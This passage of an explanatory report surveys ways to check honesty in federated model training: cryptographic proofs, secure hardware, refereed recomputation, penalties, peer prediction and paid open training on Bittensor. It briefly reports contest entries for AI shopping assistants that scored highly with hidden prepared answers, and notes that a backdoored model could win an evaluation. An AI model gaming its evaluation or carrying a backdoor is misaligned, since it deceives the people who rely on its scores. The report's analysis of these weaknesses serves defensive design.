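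Giskard guarantees output, but requires f to be below n/4. Touat and colleagues designed it for at least 10,000 participants and tested it with up to a million. It would work poorly for ten hospitals, because the noise it adds to each count is no smaller when the group is small. For a single parameter, the noise at a typical privacy setting (ρ = 1 in the paper's notation) would shift each of the 11 counts by about two participants. That hardly affects a median of 10,000 values but could easily make a median of ten useless.

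### Proving that a participant trained as agreed

A participant could also prove that it produced its update using the agreed training procedure, which would prevent it from making one up.

With a zero-knowledge proof, a hospital can convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to its X-rays without disclosing them. It can then prove that it computed its update by running the agreed program on those X-rays. If the hospital changes an image after committing or skips a step, the proof fails.

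Even much simpler proofs can be slow. Jiang and colleagues timed RoFL, a single-server system in which participants prove only that their updates are within a size limit. With four participants, a round took 31 minutes for a model with 62,000 parameters and about eight hours for one with 818,000. The version of AlphaFL that withstands collusion took 8 and 96 seconds for the same two models, but it sent about 120 times as much data.

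Proofs of the training itself are now possible for medium-sized models. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, produced them for an image-recognition network with ten million parameters. Each training step used 16 images and took 15 minutes to prove. At that rate, a hospital with 1,600 X-rays would need 25 hours to prove that it had trained on each of them once. The proof is only 1.6 megabytes, and the other hospitals could verify it in 0.13 seconds, however many steps it covers.

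### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor then signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. If every hospital trained on such hardware, each could check that the others had run the agreed code.

Hardware protection takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* that the GPU's protected mode usually slowed large language models by less than 7 per cent. They measured models answering questions, not training, but the result suggests that hardware protection is practical for models much larger than cryptographic proofs can handle.

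The consortium has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of each machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) extracted secret keys from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors by attaching a device to the memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign false statements about what a machine has run. Chip makers generally exclude such physical attacks from their guarantees, but a dishonest hospital has physical access to its own computers. The consortium could reduce this risk by having an outside company house the machines, although if one company housed them all, a security failure there could compromise every machine.

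### Recomputing only the disputed step

A third approach is to have several parties repeat the training and settle any disagreement by recomputing a small part of it. Suppose a hospital pays two cloud companies to run the same 1,000 training steps. If they return the same model, the hospital accepts it. If not, a referee asks both for a fingerprint of their model after step 500. If the fingerprints match, the disagreement began later. If not, it began at or before that step. Each such question halves the range left to search, so ten are enough to find the first step at which the companies' results differ. The referee recomputes that step and rejects the company that got it wrong.

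*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) develops this method for machine learning. Its referee needs very little computing power because it narrows the dispute further, to a single operation within the step. One honest checker is enough, because it wins every dispute however many others return a false result, whereas in a vote among three checkers, two dishonest ones would outvote the honest one. However, the referee must be honest, and if all the checkers collude on the same false result, no dispute arises.

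The method also requires honest checkers to get exactly the same numbers, but different graphics processors often produce different ones. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With four digits of precision, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, while adding the two 0.4s together first gives 1,001. Verde comes with software that performs operations in the same order on all hardware.

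The main obstacle to using refereed recomputation to check hospitals' training is that every checker needs the training data. A hospital may trust two cloud companies with its X-rays, but it joined a federated project because it couldn't share the images with the other members. Refereed recomputation is more useful for checking the server. If all the participants may see the updates, any of them can recalculate the median and challenge a false result, so one honest hospital can expose a dishonest server.

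### Correct training on false data

A zero-knowledge proof shows that an update came from a particular dataset, an attestation shows that a particular program ran, and refereed recomputation shows that the checkers' calculation was right. None shows that the X-rays came from real patients or that the diagnoses are correct. The machines with reversed labels in Yin and colleagues' experiment would have passed all three checks, because they trained as agreed.

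Signatures can extend the check to the source of the data. If an X-ray machine signed every image with a key that the hospital couldn't extract, the hospital could prove that it had trained only on signed images, which it couldn't have invented on a computer. But the signature wouldn't cover the diagnosis, which a radiologist adds later, and the consortium would have to trust the machine's maker.

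Commitments also make audits more effective. Without one, a hospital that had trained on invented X-rays could show the auditors a different, genuine set. If it had published a commitment before training, the auditors could check that they were looking at the same data.

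## Payments and penalties that make honesty worthwhile

Since cryptographic checks can't rule out invented X-rays, a consortium can also try to make lying unprofitable through payments and penalties. The proof that no rule can withstand lying by half the participants assumed that lying costs nothing, which is no longer true if liars lose money.

Payments and penalties influence only rational participants, which cheat when they expect to gain from it. They don't deter Byzantine participants, which may accept any loss, for instance because an intruder controls them. But if every member is rational, nobody has to assume that most are honest by nature, because the right penalty makes honesty each member's best choice.

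### What a competitor gains by lying

A simplified game, invented here as an illustration, shows how large the penalty must be. Suppose that n companies average their estimates of some number, and one company adds an error a to its report. The average moves by a/n. The company knows this and subtracts a/n from its own copy, but each of its n − 1 rivals ends up with an extra squared error of a²/n². If the company values its rivals' total squared error at weight λ, it gains

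λ(n − 1)a²/n².

A penalty of ca² deters a lie of size a when c is greater than λ(n − 1)/n². With λ = 1, the threshold for c is 0.09 for ten participants and 0.22 for three. Small groups need heavier penalties because each member has more influence on the average. The same c deters small and large lies because the gain from lying and the penalty both grow with a².

To set this penalty, the consortium would have to know λ, which a company has no reason to reveal, and a, the size of the lie, which nobody else can observe.

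### Penalising distance from the average

*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) presents a penalty that doesn't require knowing *a*. In its game, each participant reports the average of its own data and may add random noise, a fixed shift or both. The participant then corrects the result for its own manipulation and decides how much weight to give the others' reports. Its reward is its rivals' average squared error minus *s* times its own squared error, where *s* measures how much it values its own accuracy.

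Without penalties, each participant gains by adding more noise, as long as participants pay any attention to each other's reports. The game therefore has no equilibrium (a situation where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone) with limited lying. If something limits the noise, such as a fear of sending implausible numbers, collaboration can still be useful. Suppose ten participants each add noise as large as the natural error in their reports. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, their squared error is 18 per cent of what it would be if they worked alone, compared with 10 per cent if all were honest.

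The penalty depends on how far a report mᵢ is from the average report m̄. The server charges each participant

C‖mᵢ − m̄‖²

and divides the money equally among the others. Dorner and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium if

C > 1 / ((n − 1)² − 1).

This is 0.0125 for ten participants and 0.33 for three. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the simplified game, where the cheat cared about its rivals' total error instead of their average error. With two participants, no penalty works, because both reports are equally far from their average, so the payments cancel out.

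Suppose again that nine hospitals send 1 and the tenth sends −19. The average is −1 instead of 1, so each rival has a squared error of 4, which is the tenth hospital's gain. Its report is 18 away from the average, so it pays 324C. The other nine are each 2 away and pay 4C, and the tenth hospital receives a ninth of each payment. Its net payment is 320C, which equals its gain of 4 when C = 0.0125, so any higher C makes the lie unprofitable.

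If everyone is honest, each participant's expected net payment is zero. A participant then benefits from joining if the others join honestly and s is above n/(n − 1)², which is 0.12 for ten participants and 0.75 for three. In a group of three, a company that cares much more about harming its rivals than about its own accuracy may prefer to stay out.

### Penalties during training

Dorner and colleagues proved that, in multi-round training, a large enough C keeps the noise that rational participants add below any chosen level. The proof covers a class of simple models called strongly convex, and random noise whose size the participants fix in advance. It doesn't cover backdoors or updates that push the model in a chosen direction.

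They also tested the penalty on a neural network that recognises handwritten characters. The participants were 3,597 writers, three of whom sent updates in each step. A third of the writers could add noise to their updates, and were rewarded more when the final model's error was higher. Without penalties, these writers earned more by adding more noise. With a large enough penalty constant C, they did best by adding almost none.

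With the penalty parameter C set to 0.0002, 90 per cent of honest participants paid less than 0.006 over the whole training, measured in the same units as the model's error. Adding heavy noise raised that error by 0.042, and a quarter of this value of C was enough to make such noise unprofitable. Replacing the mean with the median didn't remove the motive to cheat, because participants could do as much damage by adding more noise, but the penalty still worked with the median.

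For consortia that can't or won't exchange money, Dorner and colleagues proposed that the server return a less accurate result to participants whose reports are far from the average. With C = 0.0125, the hospital that sent −19 would receive the average plus random noise with a typical size of 2, while the others' noise would be about 0.2. This deters only participants that want the result, because one that relies entirely on its own data loses nothing and can lie without limit. Dorner and colleagues overlooked this case in their original theorem and discovered the gap when they used a language model to translate their results into Lean, a program that checks proofs.

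### Collusion and unusual data

The guarantee that honesty is best for each participant applies only when the others are honest, so it doesn't cover groups that cheat together. Dorner and colleagues expect the penalty to withstand small coalitions but not one large enough to shift the average.

The penalty can fail when hospitals collude. Suppose k of n hospitals all add the same error and tell each other, so that each can correct its own copy. In this game, cheating is then unprofitable for them only if C is greater than k²/(n(n − 2k)).

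| Colluding hospitals out of ten | C must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | no penalty is enough |

If five hospitals collude, both groups are equally far from the average and nobody pays. If six collude, the honest hospitals are further from the average, so they pay the liars. The scheme therefore still needs an honest majority, unless something prevents the members from colluding.

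Raising C to deter coalitions also raises the penalty for honest participants whose data are unusual. If nine adult hospitals send 1 and an honest children's hospital sends −3, the children's hospital pays a net 12.8C. This is 0.16 if C is set to deter a single cheat and 10.2 if it is set to deter four, and the hospital may have to pay it in every round. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that participants who expect their data to be unusual may not join, although the model may need their data most. Their theory avoids the problem by assuming that no participant can predict whether its own data are unusual.

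### Rewarding agreement without knowing the truth

Dorner and colleagues' penalty is a form of peer prediction, which scores each report by comparing it with other participants' reports when nobody knows the right answer. *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2026) applies the idea to rewards for federated learning. The rewards are designed so that honest work and honest reporting earn at least as much, on average, as any other strategy.

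Paying participants for agreement alone would fail, because they could all give the same answer without doing any work. A common solution is to subtract the rate at which their answers would match by chance. Suppose two hospitals label the same X-rays, half of which show pneumonia, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. They agree on 82 per cent of the images. Their labels for two different images match only half the time, so their score is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. A hospital that always answers "healthy" agrees with the other half the time in both comparisons and scores zero.

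But the two hospitals can cheat together by answering "pneumonia" whenever the image's file number is odd. They then agree on every shared image and on half of the mismatched ones, which gives them 0.50, more than honest work would. The usual proofs assume that participants can't coordinate on such irrelevant signals.

Most peer-prediction schemes guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average score. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that this makes honesty the best choice only if a participant's benefit rises in proportion to its score. If a consortium expels any member who scores below some level, a hospital may prefer a dishonest strategy with a lower average score but less risk of expulsion. Their scheme avoids this problem, but its guarantee covers only questions with two possible answers.

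The alternative is to score participants on data with known answers. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) describes several methods that do this. These methods don't depend on what other participants report, but the consortium needs trusted reference data.

### Paying strangers to train a model

The largest practical tests of payment come from language models that strangers trained together over the internet. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) presented a scheme called Gauntlet and used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone could join without approval. The scheme ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own digital currency.

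A validator, which has to put some of its own currency at risk, scores the updates:

1. In each round it picks five participants at random and measures how much each update reduces the model's error on a random sample of the training text.
2. It ranks the five and adjusts their long-term ratings, because scores from single rounds vary too much.
3. It checks whether each update helps more on text it had assigned to that participant than on other text. Someone who copies another participant's update, or sends the same update from several accounts, should show no such advantage.
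4. It multiplies the rating by a running average of these checks. Payment rises with the square of the result, measured from the lowest score, so that running one strong account pays better than running several weak ones.

Participants that send updates late, in the wrong format or from an outdated model lose a quarter of their running average each time. The system scales the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants to the same length, as FLTrust does, and then averages them.

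After 20,000 rounds, the model did about as well as a conventionally trained one on three standard tests. It improved faster than the conventional model in the first half of training, which suggests that participants processed extra data to earn more. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a harmful update can get through once before the sender's score falls.

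*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) later used Gauntlet in a much larger run, training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At least 70 participants contributed in total. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round and the system used 17 of the updates, with a maximum of 20. The model performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in its own data centres in 2023.

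These results show that payment can attract useful work from strangers. They provide much less evidence about sabotage, because neither study planted attackers or measured how many participants were dishonest. The number of accounts also doesn't show how many independent people or companies controlled them. Open participation is not yet standard for the largest distributed runs. Macrocosmos AI's *Orion-100B*, a report on a model with about 100 billion parameters, lists it as a future aim.

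A later contest on the same part of Bittensor avoided averaging. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, participants took the current best model, improved it however they liked and submitted the result. A submission replaced the current model only if it was clearly better at predicting the same samples of text. Between June and August 2026, 203 of 2,163 challengers succeeded, producing a final model with 8.6 billion parameters. This design relies on an honest evaluator rather than an honest majority of participants. A model with a backdoor could still win, because the test measures only ordinary performance.

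### How participants exploit the rules

Participants who work for payment try to raise their scores, whether or not this improves the model. An earlier Bittensor contest paid only the owner of the best model. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) report in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that this encouraged participants to keep good models to themselves. IOTA instead pays for each completed piece of work, and validators repeat some of the work without telling participants when they are being monitored.

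TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reports that participants in another contest, Crusades, "broke" its first version within a day, and the organisers had to replace it. Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* reports that in a contest for AI shopping assistants, programs with prepared answers took over the top of the rankings within weeks, scoring above 90 per cent without doing any shopping. When the organisers looked for such answers, some participants hid them in simple codes.

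Hiding updates for privacy can make free-riding easier. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) compares two ways of paying 30 participants, five of whom were free-riders. In the ordinary version, the reward depended on the quality of the update, so random noise earned almost nothing. In the private version, the system could check only whether an update passed a fixed threshold. Late in training, random noise regularly passed, and the free-riders earned as much as honest participants.

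Even a good score may not determine who gets paid. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analyses nearly two years of payments across the network and finds that earnings depended strongly on how much currency a participant had staked, but only weakly on performance. Participants also risk the currency losing value. It fell by 15 per cent after Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter model, announced in April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that the company accused a Bittensor co-founder of suspending payments, which he denied being able to do.

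### What hospitals and banks could use

A consortium of hospitals could adopt Gauntlet's practice of paying for updates that improve the model on a test set, and its use of ratings over many rounds. But the check on assigned data wouldn't work, because Gauntlet's validator has all the training text and decides who trains on what, while each hospital has its own confidential X-rays. The validator also reads every update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. And Gauntlet scales all updates to the same length on the assumption that participants have similar data.

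The strangers on Bittensor are also easier to replace than hospitals, because they contribute computing power, while each hospital contributes data that nobody else has. If the test set contains only adult patients, a children's hospital will earn little however good its work is.

Organisations have names, assets and reputations. A hospital can't easily return under a new name after the others expel it, and it can put down a deposit in ordinary money.

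### Deposits and exclusion

A deposit makes the penalty easier to collect, because the consortium already has the money. In *DeRelayL* (2026), participants pay a deposit to receive the current model and get it back after training. A participant that takes the model and never trains has in effect bought it for the price of the deposit. To prevent this, the deposit must be higher than the cost of training, and the consortium must be able to tell real training from fake.

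If detection is unlikely, the deposit must be much larger than the gain from cheating. Suppose a company would gain €1 million by cheating and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. Its deposit must be above €10 million, and ten such members would have to deposit more than €100 million in total. An honest member with a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly found guilty would expect to lose €100,000. Public hospitals could hardly accept such terms. More frequent audits would allow smaller deposits. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (2025) describes a scheme for hospitals and other organisations that audits selected updates and penalises false reports.

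A computer program can collect the deposit automatically, but only for violations it can recognise. It can detect an incorrect payment record, for example, but not an invented X-ray. *SettleFL* (2026) presents a system that pays participants over a blockchain and takes the deposit of anyone it catches making a false entry or a false accusation. A participant that proves someone else's violation receives a reward but has to pay a transaction fee. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the reward is higher than the fee. Otherwise, everyone prefers to collect their own payment and leave the checking to others.

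The threat of expulsion costs the consortium nothing in advance. Suppose membership is worth €2 million a year to the same company. With five years left, expulsion would cost it €10 million, so a 10 per cent chance of detection is just enough to offset the €1 million gain. In the last year, the chance would have to be 50 per cent. Once the company has the finished model, the threat deters it only if it wants to join future projects.

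The other members may not carry out the threat either, because they would lose the cheat's data. Malkani's tests showed that losing a large hospital can reduce accuracy as much as an attack, so the others might prefer to keep one that cheated only slightly.

A member that loses its deposit may also go to court to get it back. English courts don't enforce a penalty for breach of contract that is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interests, and American courts generally require agreed damages to be a reasonable estimate of the loss. Low detection rates can make it necessary to set the deposit at ten times the gain from cheating, which might not meet these standards. Dorner and colleagues' charge may be easier to defend as a price, since every member pays it according to a formula and nobody has to prove a breach. The children's hospital would still have to agree to it when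 it signed the contract.
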